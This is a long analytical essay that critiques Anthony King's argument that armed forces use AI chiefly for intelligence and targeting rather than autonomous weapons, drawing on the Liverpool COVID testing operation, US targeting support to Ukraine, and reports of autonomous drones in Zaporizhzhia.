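# Anthony King on digital targeting and the use of AI in military intelligence

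## What targeting involves, and King's case that AI serves intelligence more than autonomous weapons

Anthony King, a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter, has written on urban fighting, military command and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In *Digital Targeting* (2024), he argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data and find targets, and far less to make weapons that fight on their own.

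Most academic work on military AI has concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. King thinks this literature neglects the staff work that comes before anyone fires. He argues that AI has already changed that work.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces decide what to attack through a repeated procedure called the targeting cycle. Suppose enemy guns are shelling a town and a commander wants to stop them.

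| Step | In the example | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | The commander orders an end to the shelling within a week. | Hardly at all. |
| Find and nominate | Analysts compare satellite pictures, intercepted radio calls and drone video. They notice lorries visiting a barn every night and propose the barn as an ammunition store. | Programs can sort the images, flag the lorries, link the sources and propose the barn themselves. |
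| Check | Other analysts look for an innocent explanation, and a lawyer weighs the likely harm to civilians. | Programs can retrieve older images and estimate how many people live nearby. |
| Choose a weapon | Planners compare guns, rockets and aircraft. | Programs can rank the options by range, stock and blast. |
| Approve and strike | The commander gives the order and a crew fires. | Programs can pass on coordinates, steer the weapon or, in an autonomous weapon, make the final selection. |
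| Assess | Analysts compare pictures from before and after the strike. The result shapes the next round. | Programs can compare the images. |

Target nomination is the step at which an analyst or a program proposes a person, place or object for attack. It usually depends on data fusion, which combines information from different sources, such as satellite images and radio calls, into one picture. A decision support system is a program that analyses data and makes recommendations to people with the authority to act. The usual worry about such systems is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The kill chain is officers' term for the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it. It does not include setting aims, and the standard American version adds a final step, assessing the result.

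King does not set out this doctrine or formally define "digital targeting". He uses the phrase to mean finding targets by combining large amounts of data, often with AI. Judging from his examples, this seems to belong mostly to the nomination stage of the cycle above and partly to checking, though he does not place it there himself.

### From drone swarms to data

King begins his argument by criticizing other scholars, citing about twenty works. He says that when these scholars discuss lethal autonomy, they mostly have in mind drone swarms, which are large groups of aircraft directed by AI with no human pilot. He accepts that real swarm experiments have taken place. The US Defense Department flew 103 micro-drones together in 2016, and a Chinese state company flew 119 fixed-wing drones in 2017. At Fort Irwin in California, the US Army sent 97 drones against a designated target, though these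 followed a preset program.

King disputes that such trials can support a forecast. He draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that people never observe causation itself, only that certain things have always gone together. King says there is no evidence about the future, so any prediction about swarms is speculation, however plausible. He proposes to look instead at what armed forces have done with AI in the recent past.

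King argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data. He grants that automated weapons such as the Phalanx and Patriot systems have been in service for years, and that AI has a place in planning, cyber operations and propaganda. But he thinks it matters most in intelligence, and especially in targeting. The best-known example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, which later added other data and targeting software. King's own evidence comes from two cases, the British Army's help with COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020 and American targeting support to Ukraine in 2022.

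King therefore thinks that scholars who ask whether machines should kill have overlooked a change already under way, the rise of what he calls a "military-tech complex". This is an alliance of armed forces, defence ministries and technology companies that supplies data, software and staff to operations. In his 2025 book, *AI, Automation, and War*, he also proposes the term "military-tech teaming", in place of the more usual "human-machine teaming", for officers and civilian technologists working together in a headquarters.

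The method has two weaknesses. First, Hume's doubt applies to every inference from past to future, even cautious ones, and King makes such an inference when he writes that intelligence "is likely to remain the primary military function for AI". Second, his sample consists of two operations that he picked, in both of which soldiers used data to find things. These can show that digital targeting happens, and how, but not that it is the principal use of AI, because that is a claim about proportions and would need some kind of count.

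### What the policy papers can prove

King broadens his evidence somewhat by surveying official papers. The American one is the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary. The commissioners expected AI to "revolutionize the practice of intelligence". They expected machines to sift data from all sources, translate, merge data sets and direct analysts to what mattered, and many uses of AI in war to complement people without replacing them. King infers that the commission sees intelligence as AI's main function.

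King reads the passages on intelligence fairly, but one of his quotations is weaker evidence than he suggests. The commissioners wrote of "AI enabled micro-targeting, disinformation and cyber-operations", and King cites this as evidence that AI will improve military targeting. But "micro-targeting" appears next to "disinformation", so it more naturally means sending tailored messages to individuals, as advertisers do.

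For Britain, King uses the *National AI Strategy* and the *Data Strategy for Defence*, both from 2021, and the *Defence Command Paper Refresh* of 2023. In the data strategy, the Ministry of Defence called data "an enduring strategic asset", criticised the storage of its own data in silos, and planned a single fused dataset that algorithms could search. In the 2023 paper, it credited targeting software with a "game-changing" effect in Ukraine. King concludes that the British, too, want AI primarily for intelligence. But a data strategy would be expected to emphasise data, and even the passages he selects include autonomy. In one, Boris Johnson, the former prime minister, imagined sensors warning a soldier of an ambush, after which the soldier could choose between an air strike, a cyber attack and a swarm of drones.

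The NATO paper provides the least support for King's case. The alliance published only a summary of its 2021 AI strategy, which centres on six principles, from lawfulness to bias mitigation. King concedes that the text "does not mention targeting specifically", but argues that its heavy stress on responsible use implies targeting. That stress could equally imply autonomous weapons, or no particular use.

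These papers can show only what three Western institutions intended and were willing to publish. King opens the article with the ambitions of China and Russia but leaves both out of the survey. He warns that "there is always a major gap between policy and practice", which is why he then turns to his cases. Schmidt's later career is an example of that gap. He founded Perennial Autonomy, a military start-up that works on AI-enabled unmanned systems in Ukraine. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) counts it among the key players in the spread of AI on the Ukrainian front.

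The British government's 2025 strategic defence review called for a "digital targeting web". Sensors on land, at sea and in the air would feed a common picture, so that a ship could strike something a drone had found over land. The web would carry out data fusion and target nomination on a national scale, so King could reasonably count it as support for his case. In *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, gives a figure of £1 billion for the web and sees the wider plan as a danger to the ethical and legal integrity of the armed forces.

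King responded to the review in The Conversation in June 2025, in an article that the local site Caithness Business reprinted as *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (2025). He approved of the attention to live data and AI-assisted targeting, but complained that the recommendations centred "above all" on remote and autonomous technology and that the reviewers had greatly overrated what AI and autonomy can do. He wrote that true autonomy "is still rare in combat", and he expected it to stay rare. Ukraine had about 300,000 troops in front-line combat and Russia about 400,000, while Britain planned an army of 73,000. King argued that drones and digital targeting would be useless without enough people to fight and to operate them.

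King's 2024 article used official papers as evidence that governments wanted AI for intelligence, but a year later he treated a British paper that leaned towards autonomy as wishful thinking. Both judgements may be right, in which case policy papers are poor evidence of what AI is for. His point about numbers has also become more complicated. Ukraine is short of infantry, and Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Many of those machines still need people to operate them, though not always from the trenches.

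### The argument about autonomous weapons

The arguments of the scholars King criticises do not depend on autonomous weapons already being common. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in one of his 2021 Reith Lectures that because these weapons need no operators, a small group could launch a million of them if it could buy that many, and kill on the scale of an army. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, examined the pressures on commanders to hand more of the decision to machines. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and machines react faster than people, so each side has a reason to do this even if neither likes the idea. In the journal *Survival* in 2017, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer warned that two opposing sets of fast automated systems could set each other off and turn a crisis into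 fighting before anyone had time to intervene.

This argument is about incentives, and it is urgent because governments will find it easier to limit autonomous weapons before their armies depend on them. The fact that armies spent the last decade using AI for other purposes does not refute it.

King answers his opponents more directly in a companion article, *Robot Wars* (2024). He argues that they overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much swarms depend on other weapon systems, and wrongly assume that autonomous weapons will favour the attacker.

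*The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, supports the first objection. Although the group opposes the spread of armed drones, it dismisses much of the talk about swarms as hype. In a true swarm, the aircraft fly autonomously, communicate with each other and follow common rules without a central controller. The "swarms" that armies and manufacturers advertise are usually groups of drones with a group of operators. On dependence, King's targeting article argues that even an autonomous swarm would need intelligence, from data that AI had processed, to direct it. The war in Ukraine has so far supported his doubt about the attacker's advantage. He writes in The Conversation that drones have made large manoeuvres at the front almost impossible, which helps the defender.

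These are good objections to the idea that swarms will dominate the battlefield. They hardly weaken Russell's argument, because his cheap killing machines would need neither coordination nor artillery support if their targets were civilians. They also have little bearing on a single drone that picks its own target, which is the kind of weapon that appeared over Ukraine.

### Zaporizhzhia and after

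On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that, according to Ukrainian investigators, AI had guided the drone without a human operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report by the Russian exile news site, gives their evidence. The drone had a camera but no antenna for an operator to control it. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The one from the fatal drone was unencrypted, so they could view its stored images of the terrain and examine its code, which showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the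 software selects the exact point of attack on approach, for instance a propane tank.

The evidence is detailed, but it comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. Accounts of the impact also differ. The Norwegian news agency NTB, in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), wrote that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and that the debris killed the three. If that is right, Russia sent such a weapon into a city, but the software did not select the people who died. A person had also chosen the petrol station. The drone fits the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon only for the last stretch of its flight.

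It was not part of a swarm in the strict sense either. The radio silence that points to autonomy also suggests that the six drones were not communicating with each other. The episode therefore weakens King's scepticism about autonomy more than his scepticism about swarms.

It may not have been the first such killing, either. According to Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test two years before his report. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) claims a first only for civilian deaths, and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) only for deaths that Russia inflicted.

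Both armies are still testing autonomous strikes. Ukraine says that Russia has tried out autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is running its own trials in Crimea. Meduza reports that both sides have used machine vision at scale only in the final seconds of an attack, to keep a drone on a target that an operator has already chosen. A September survey by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), likewise found that AI helps drones to navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Fedorov's much larger figure, reported by Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, covers drones of every kind, so it does not show how many strikes are autonomous. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has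 warned that AI may take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027, as Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

King's thesis contains three claims, and some could be true even if others are false. One is that militaries used AI for intelligence before they used it for autonomous weapons. This is fairly safe if "AI" means machine learning, since Maven began in 2017 and the reports of autonomous killing came years later. If older automation counts as AI, the order reverses, because Phalanx guns were defending ships decades before Maven.

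Intelligence is plausibly still the main military use of AI, but nobody has proven it. Software that proposes targets has spread since 2024 and is the subject of the disputes over Gaza and Iran. Machine vision on cheap drones has also spread since then, and nobody has published a count that would allow a comparison.

King's claim that scholars exaggerate the danger of autonomy has held up least well. It was a judgement about risk, which a record of past use could inform but not settle. In 2024 King could still call the takeover of the battlefield by machines a "speculative issue", but two armies are now testing weapons that make the final selection of targets themselves.

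King's distinction between intelligence and autonomous weapons is also getting harder to draw. In a Radio Free Europe report (Мартищенко, *«Знайшов – уразив»*, "Found it, hit it"), a Ukrainian serviceman describes AI that detects a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it, and marks it with a square. The pilot still decides whether to attack, but the program on board the weapon has already nominated the target, with only seconds left for anyone to check it.

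## The Liverpool COVID testing operation as a case of targeting

King's first case is a COVID testing operation in Liverpool, a city of about half a million people. In November 2020 the British Army helped the city test residents whether or not they had symptoms. King thinks looking for a virus in a city resembles looking for insurgents there, so he treats the operation as a small example of how a headquarters uses data to find targets.

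### The pilot and its data

Liverpool had the highest COVID rate in England when planning for the testing began. At the end of October, the Department of Health and Social Care offered the city lateral flow tests, which give a result within an hour without a laboratory. The department wanted to test 75% of people without symptoms within two weeks. City leaders negotiated a slower plan of repeated voluntary testing, according to the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool Covid-SMART Community Testing Pilot* (2021), an evaluation that the department sponsored.

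About 2,000 soldiers under 8 Engineer Brigade, commanded by Brigadier Joe Fossey, had arrived by 2 November. Six test sites opened on 6 November, and 37 were running by 11 November. The Army handed them over to the city's contractors on 3 December. King calls this a 90-day operation, but Fossey counted five weeks in *Testing times in Liverpool* (2020), a blog post he wrote a week after the handover.

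The department had asked for 48 sites, based on a calculation of testing capacity that did not cover where to put them. Each site would have 20 booths, each testing six people an hour for 12 hours, for a total of 1,440 tests a day. Together, the 48 sites could test 69,120 people a day, about 14% of the city.

The brigade needed health data for this. Combined Intelligence for Population Health Action (CIPHA) links NHS, council and public health records for about 2.7 million people in Liverpool and the surrounding region. Iain Buchan, a public health physician and data scientist at the University of Liverpool, led its design. During the pilot, it took in test results and updated dashboards every 30 minutes, showing uptake by site and social group. King reports that the NHS at first did not want to share its data with the Army, and that the Ministry of Defence had to change its own permissions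 before the brigade could combine the data with its mapping tools. The soldiers saw totals for each area but did not see people's names.

Captain Tom de Silva and Staff Sergeant Arran Burt, both in their twenties, made up the brigade's mapping cell. Fossey wanted to know where the virus was, where his soldiers were, and where they needed to be.

### How the choice of sites changed

Planners chose the first testing sites with almost no analysis. They divided the city by council wards and began with six council buildings, because the council could approve those quickly. De Silva told King that the sites went in "random spots, with agreed access, as speed was the priority".

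The cell then split the wards into sectors and coloured them by population density, with purple for the most crowded. Software calculated where to put a limited number of sites, though King does not say exactly what it optimised. He says the sectors were known as "Modifiable Area Unit Problems", but geographers use that term for the problem that the results of such maps depend on where someone draws the boundaries. For example, a tower block can turn a small sector purple without changing the colour of a large one.

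Population density could not show where people were infected, so the cell added readings from waste water. Infected people can shed the virus into the sewers even if they have no symptoms and never take a test. A government health body supplied the measurements, and brigade staff compared them with the infections recorded in CIPHA. There were no readings for large parts of the city, including Everton. A sewer sample mixes the waste of everyone upstream, so it can identify a neighbourhood at best, although King writes that the method revealed "precisely" where infected people were using the toilet. De Silva said that the method "confirmed assumptions".

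The cell next looked for people the existing sites had missed. Its "neglect map" combined population density with how long ago residents last had a test site within a 15-minute walk. Software could calculate the walking times and overlay the layers. Officers had decided that a long gap counted as neglect, and chose to put the poorest and most crowded districts first. They concluded that the early sites had favoured "the worried well and the affluent".

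Commanders also rearranged the test sites in response to visitor counts. After about ten days, a fixed site had tested nearly everyone nearby who was willing to come, so on 20 November commanders kept 15 popular sites and moved the remaining resources to smaller ones in areas of low uptake. Mobile units worked around the fixed hubs.

The cell judged that a mobile site had to be within 800 metres of people's homes. It found straight-line distance misleading, because people walk along streets, and switched to "Manhattan distance", which adds the east-west and north-south legs of a journey as if the streets formed a grid. Suppose a site is 600 metres east and 500 metres north of a block of flats:

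- Straight line: √(600² + 500²) ≈ 781 metres, which is inside the limit.
- Street grid: 600 + 500 = 1,100 metres, which is well outside it.

A program can repeat this sum for every address in a city without learning anything from data. The sum is only an approximation, since Liverpool's streets do not form a regular grid.

NHS Test and Trace used the same 800-metre limit to decide which households to send home test kits. It posted 85,062 kits to households farther than that from a test site, but only 8.3% of the kits produced a result, so easier access to a test did not ensure that people took one.

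The last steps depended on people. The brigade put test sites in gyms and community centres that residents already used, and the health department had to approve each location. Soldiers drove through the districts twice a week to announce the mobile units. They also asked faith leaders to publicise the testing, and de Silva compared this to the *shuras*, or meetings with local elders, that the Army had held in Afghanistan.

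### Why King treats this as targeting

King argues that the brigade faced an unidentified threat among civilians in a city, much as British troops had in Iraq. The participants saw it that way too. Fossey, who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, told King that his first question was "where is the bug?" and that he wanted to find it as if it were the Taliban. Buchan, who had received threats from opponents of testing, spoke of a "battlefield situation" in which leaders had to act on poor information and then react to the results. King did these interviews in mid-2022, but Fossey was already writing about "chasing down the virus" in December 2020, so the comparison was not just hindsight.

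The procedure also resembles the targeting cycle. Commanders set an aim, the cell combined several sources to propose locations, the health department approved them, and visitor counts served as the assessment.

King's main finding is that the crucial factor was the teams that worked together, not AI, "nor even perhaps the data". He thinks Fossey and Buchan overcame the NHS's reluctance to share data because they trusted each other. He later developed this idea into "military-tech teaming". The University of Liverpool evaluators also credit working relationships that local organisations had built before the soldiers came. But they call CIPHA vital too, because it gave every organisation the same figures, so the evidence does not really show that the teams mattered more than the data.

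### Where the comparison breaks down

The case contains very little AI. King's abstract says the armed forces used "data and AI", but in his conclusion he concedes that the brigade did not routinely use machine learning. He describes CIPHA as "AI-automated", yet the functions he lists are linked records, analysis and dashboards. The evaluators did train an AI program on a sample of 5,869 tests, but its job was to read test results from photographs. Liverpool is therefore good evidence that soldiers use fused data to decide where to go, but poor evidence about AI, so King's argument about AI has to rest on Ukraine.

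King is also imprecise about what the target was. He writes in his summary that the brigade targeted "COVID-infected individuals", but its dashboards did not identify anyone. The mapping cell chose places for a voluntary service, and infected people came forward by themselves. The NHS came closer to King's description than the soldiers did. From 23 November it used CIPHA to pick out people with a positive lateral flow result and offer them a laboratory test at a local site, and the share who took one within five days rose from 19% to 79%. An army that means to attack people has to find particular individuals within a neighbourhood, which the Liverpool brigade never had to do.

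Insurgents may also try to deceive the people tracking them, which a virus does not. An insurgent who learns that an army is tracking phones can leave his at home or give it to somebody else. Liverpool had a milder version of this problem, because some residents avoided tests for fear of losing income if they had to isolate. The test data were therefore thinnest where infection was most common. Residents could not opt out of the sewage readings so easily, which made the readings a useful check. King mentions both the avoidance and the sewage but does not connect them, although together they are probably the closest parallel with intelligence work against people who are hiding.

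A badly placed test site wasted money and staff time, but commanders could move it once they had counted the visitors. De Silva thought another 20 hours of planning would have saved a lot of money. A strike on the wrong house, by contrast, kills people and cannot be undone, so the Liverpool operation offers no evidence on whether officers would properly check a program's proposal when lives depended on it.

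Most of King's evidence on how the brigade worked comes from Fossey, Buchan and de Silva, who all helped run the operation. He quotes no residents or critics. Angela Raffle, a public health consultant at the University of Bristol, was more critical in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to full report on the Liverpool COVID-SMART Community Testing pilot* (2021). She suggested that an honest headline for the evaluation would warn against imposing piecemeal testing schemes run by separate agencies.

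### What the testing achieved

King gives two conflicting versions of the results. In one passage, infection rates "fell to around a fifth" of their earlier level, a drop of about 80%, and hospital cases fell to around a quarter. In another, case rates were "down by 20 percent" by mid-December and hospital cases had fallen by 43%.

The second version is close to the published estimates. The University of Liverpool's *First rapid testing roll-out saw 32% reduction in Covid-19 hospitalisations* gives a 21% decrease in case rates up to mid-December, compared with similar places that had no mass testing. Liverpool's own rate fell much further, from 680 per 100,000 people to under 100 in about six weeks, according to Liverpool Express' *Covid test centre troops set to receive Freedom of Liverpool* (2020), but England was in lockdown for four of those weeks.

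The advantage did not last. Over the whole period to the end of April 2021, the evaluators estimated that Liverpool had 9.5% more cases than its comparison group, with a range from 5% fewer to 27% more. They thought looser restrictions in the city in December might partly explain this.

An early critic quoted by the Science Media Centre saw no evidence that testing had changed either cases or hospital admissions. Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2022) later found evidence of an effect on admissions in *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions*, published in the BMJ. They compared Liverpool with a synthetic control, an artificial city built from 6,290 neighbourhoods elsewhere in England. They weighted the neighbourhoods to match Liverpool on deprivation, age, population density and four other characteristics, and on weekly COVID admissions before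 testing could have had an effect. They then measured how far admissions in Liverpool diverged from those in the synthetic control.

Up to 3 December, Liverpool had 43% fewer admissions than the synthetic city, a difference of about 146 people. Up to 2 January, it had 25% fewer, a difference of about 239. The January figures are corrected for Liverpool's looser restrictions in December. Without that correction, the difference was 16% and could have been due to chance.

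The study compares mass testing with no mass testing, so it cannot separate the effect of the choice of sites from the effects of the tests, the publicity or the presence of 2,000 soldiers. The timing also weakens King's case. Zhang and colleagues assumed that testing would take at least two weeks to affect admissions. Admissions up to 3 December would then reflect testing up to about 19 November, the day before commanders moved resources to the neglected areas. CIPHA had informed some earlier choices of site, but the largest benefit appeared before the main redeployment could have contributed much.

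In *Evaluating social and spatial inequalities of large scale rapid lateral flow SARS-CoV-2* (2021), published in The Lancet Regional Health – Europe, Green, García-Fiñana and colleagues divided Liverpool into 298 small areas and modelled how test uptake varied with deprivation, internet use and walking distance to a test site, allowing for age, sex and ethnicity. By the end of January 2021, 53% of residents in the least deprived fifth of areas had taken a test, but only 32% in the most deprived fifth, where tests were also more likely to be positive. Each extra kilometre of walking distance to a test site was associated with 11% fewer tests.

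The distance result gives the cell's approach some support, but it is a correlation between areas and does not show how many more people would have come if a site had moved. It also suggests that better siting could have only a limited effect, since most of the cell's adjustments shortened walks by much less than a kilometre, and deprived areas had lower uptake even after the model allowed for distance. The gap between rich and poor areas narrowed from January, when the soldiers had left and the city was aiming its publicity at people who could not work from home.

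These studies are not fully independent of King's witnesses. Buchan led the university's evaluation and co-wrote both papers, and Mark Green, the lead author of the uptake study, had helped the mapping cell choose sites. A direct test of data-led siting would have compared areas where the cell picked the sites with areas where the council picked them for convenience. The evaluators say the pilot began too quickly for them to set up a randomised comparison.

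## American targeting support to Ukraine and the place of private companies

King's second case is the US Army XVIII Airborne Corps's support for Ukraine. The corps is based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina and keeps troops ready to deploy anywhere at short notice. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the corps sent a forward headquarters to Wiesbaden in Germany. King argues that its staff used AI to find Russian command posts and passed the locations to the Ukrainians, who fired on them. Unlike the Liverpool operation, this case involves machine learning and real strikes.

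### From Project Maven to Wiesbaden

The corps learned its methods largely from Project Maven. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, had served in Afghanistan in the 2000s and believed that poor intelligence was getting American troops and civilians killed. *Rules of engagement* (Cullen, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. She writes that Cukor pursued AI for intelligence rather than targeting, and wanted people to keep the final decision on targets. But better intelligence naturally led to better targeting. This supports King's view that AI entered the armed forces through intelligence, though it also suggests that "intelligence" programs may contribute almost directly to strikes.

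Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, took its place soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The project produced the targeting software Maven Smart System, which the corps first used in late 2020 in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) treats the corps's work with technology companies as a rare success in military software.

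King tells this story through two commanders, Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, who led the corps from 2019 to 2022, and his successor, Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue. Both came from special operations forces, which had used data to hunt insurgent leaders since General Stanley McChrystal's command in Baghdad in 2004. Donahue worked at the Pentagon in 2017 and 2018 and reportedly learned all he could from Cukor. Kurilla is said to have used Maven's tools in Afghanistan and told senior officers, "I have seen what it can do. We are never going back." King's only source for the Kurilla account is an anonymous US Air Force general. For the Donahue account, he cites the same general and a 2023 book by Paul Scharre. The dates for Kurilla are hard to reconcile, because the only senior special operations post of his that King dates ran from 2012 to 2014, and Maven began in 2017.

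King also says that Kurilla appointed a civilian chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, at the corps, and that Donahue created a data cell and replaced Moore in 2022 with Jared Summers, a former Exxon executive. But U.S. Central Command (2022), which Kurilla commanded by then, announced in October 2022 that it had hired Moore as its own first chief technology officer. The announcement lists her earlier jobs without mentioning the corps, so King seems to have placed her in the wrong headquarters.

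Summers served from 2021 to 2023, according to *XVIII Airborne Corps Honors Outgoing Chief Technology Officer* (Visser, 2023), an Army news story that King cites. The story quotes Donahue calling Summers "our first Chief Technology Officer", a line that King repeats without noticing that it rules out Moore. Donahue commanded the 82nd Airborne Division until March 2022, according to Military Times' *Fort Liberty's 18th Airborne Corps changes leadership* (2024), so the corps must have hired Summers under Kurilla.

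If anything, the correction helps King's argument, because it means the corps had a technologist in place before the war. FedScoop's *Army's 18th Airborne Corps hires former Exxon executive as CTO* describes the post as part of Project Ridgway, a plan to make the corps "AI-ready". The plan also sent soldiers on data courses and held contests for apps they had written.

### The evidence for the targeting system

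In King's reconstruction, staff in Wiesbaden gathered satellite images, social media posts, and intercepted phone and radio messages, and Palantir's software combined them. The Americans then gave the Ukrainians precise locations. Palantir had refined the software between 2014 and 2018 in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), when small applications searched particular sets of data and sent automatic warnings if key signs appeared.

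Suppose a satellite image shows lorries parked beside a school, intercepts show a dozen radios transmitting from the same street, and a soldier posts a photograph of the building. Each clue has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest a headquarters. Software can look for this kind of match across a whole front, while a person could make it for one school.

King has little direct evidence that the corps worked this way. He cites the anonymous general on the careers of Kurilla and Donahue, but not on any target. His main source on the targeting is a December 2022 column by David Ignatius of The Washington Post, who had seen Palantir's software demonstrated in Kyiv. Ignatius wrote that Ukraine's NATO partners ran a much larger version from a command post outside the country. King added the words "XVIII Airborne Corps" in square brackets when he quoted the column.

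The corps had largely gone home by the time the column appeared. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported in early November that it had recently returned to North Carolina, while Donahue had stayed in Wiesbaden and other Army staff were doing the work in the meantime. Ignatius may well have been describing a system the corps had set up, but in the passages King quotes, he explains what the system can do and does not connect it to any particular strike.

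King also gets the name of the organisation wrong for this period. He says the corps took command of Security Assistance Group-Ukraine, which had coordinated training since 2015. The Pentagon announced that group only on 4 November 2022, as a longer-term headquarters of about 300 people to take over from the corps. The training before the war was a separate mission, as a Pentagon official explained in Air Force Times' *Long term assistance command to oversee training mission with Ukraine* (2022). The mistake does little harm to King's argument, but the official announcements do not confirm that argument, since they describe weapons deliveries and training and leave out targeting.

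In his detailed account, King writes that the corps "seems to have" done these things, but in his introduction he states without qualification that it used AI-processed data to identify Russian targets, and that strikes on them killed many soldiers and officers. He also credits the system with helping Ukraine to kill more than thirty Russian generals, without giving a source for the number. At least some of those deaths have a simpler explanation. Business Insider, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that many generals placed themselves near antennas and communications centres, which made them easier to find, and an army can locate a cluster of transmitters without AI.

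Stronger evidence of the partnership appeared after King's article, when Adam Entous of The New York Times published a long history of it in March 2025, based on interviews with officials in several countries. The Spectator's *America's involvement in Ukraine is finally being revealed* summarises Entous's account of Task Force Dragon, the operation in Wiesbaden, in which Donahue had a Polish deputy and worked closely with a Ukrainian general, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi. Entous reported that American and Ukrainian officers met each morning to choose the most valuable targets, and that an intelligence centre then located them. The Americans called the locations "points of interest" because "targets" sounded too provocative.

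This puts the American role in targeting beyond reasonable doubt. It is still unclear how much of the searching the software did. In Entous's account, officers set the priorities and analysts then looked for the targets, so people at least helped nominate them.

### The strike near Izyum

King's chief example is an attack on a Russian headquarters in the village of Zabavne, near the occupied city of Izyum. He dates it to 1 May 2022 and says Ukrainian artillery, "probably" an American HIMARS rocket launcher, killed Major General Andrei Simonov and about twenty staff officers. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the Russian armed forces, was visiting, and King says shrapnel pierced Gerasimov's thigh. King thinks the corps may have helped locate him "with complete precision".

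King gives no source for his claim that Gerasimov was wounded, and press reports contradict it. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army General Gerasimov Visited East Ukraine Frontline* (2022), the New York Times reported that the Ukrainians attacked on the evening of Saturday 30 April, after Gerasimov had left for Russia. The Washington Examiner's *Top Russian general narrowly escapes Ukrainian attack that killed 200* (2022), drawing on the same report, adds that he had stopped at a school housing Russian troops. Estimates of the dead range from King's twenty or so officers to the 200 troops in the Washington Examiner's headline.

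The weapon cannot have been a HIMARS, because Ukraine's defence minister announced the arrival of the first launchers on 23 June, nearly eight weeks later (Ukrainska Pravda, *First shipment of the American HIMARS multiple-launch rocket systems*, 2022).

The American role in the attack also seems to have been the opposite of what King suggests. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that American officials had learned of Gerasimov's trip but withheld the information from Ukraine because killing him could sharply escalate the war. The Ukrainians found out anyway. Euromaidan Press' *US warned Ukraine against killing Russian top general Gerasimov* (2022) recounts that senior American officials, after checking with the White House, asked Ukraine not to attack, but the strike was already under way. Entous later described a general rule against telling Ukraine where Russia's most senior leaders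 were, and named Gerasimov as an example.

These accounts all come from one newspaper and mostly from unnamed officials, and the Americans among them had an obvious reason to distance themselves from an attempt on Gerasimov's life. American data on the headquarters itself may also have reached Ukraine earlier. But King offers no evidence against these accounts, and the publicly available evidence indicates that Washington tried to stop the strike that is his best illustration of American targeting.

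King overlooks what the episode shows about digital targeting. The Americans knew where a valuable target was going to be but chose not to nominate it for political reasons, which better data fusion would not have changed.

The story has nevertheless spread. King used the strike again in his 2025 book, *AI, Automation, and War*, as an example of what soldiers and civilian technologists achieved together in Task Force Dragon. The book draws on more than 120 interviews, a much broader base than the article's. In 2026 the essayist chorrocks wrote in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain* that King "documents" how Palantir's software helped locate Russian commanders precisely enough to wound Gerasimov, although King had only called an American role likely.

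Without this example, King can still show that the corps had AI targeting software and a civilian technologist before the war, and that it then helped Ukraine to find targets. The corps probably used the software for this work, which is enough to support his claim that armed forces use AI for intelligence in a major war. He also claims that AI made targeting faster and more accurate. To support that, he would need a comparison with targeting done without AI, or at least one strike that clearly depended on it. His other example is a strike on a barracks full of Russian recruits on 31 December 2022. He says American software "seems to have" spotted pictures that the soldiers had posted online, but again he names no source.

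### Palantir and the military-tech complex

King's claim that the corps depended on a private company is better supported. Even with a data cell, the corps did not have enough experts to organise the data and write the algorithms, so it relied on Palantir.

Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor, founded Palantir in 2003 to supply software to American security agencies. The company began selling directly to units in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009. By 2011, more than three dozen special operations and Marine units were using its software, along with several Army units. Many found it easier to use than the Army's own intelligence system, but the Army turned down requests for it from at least 17 brigades over the next three years. Commanders in the field adopted the software well before the Army's leadership accepted it. Thiel claimed that Palantir had been essential to finding Osama bin Laden,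 but King writes that this was untrue.

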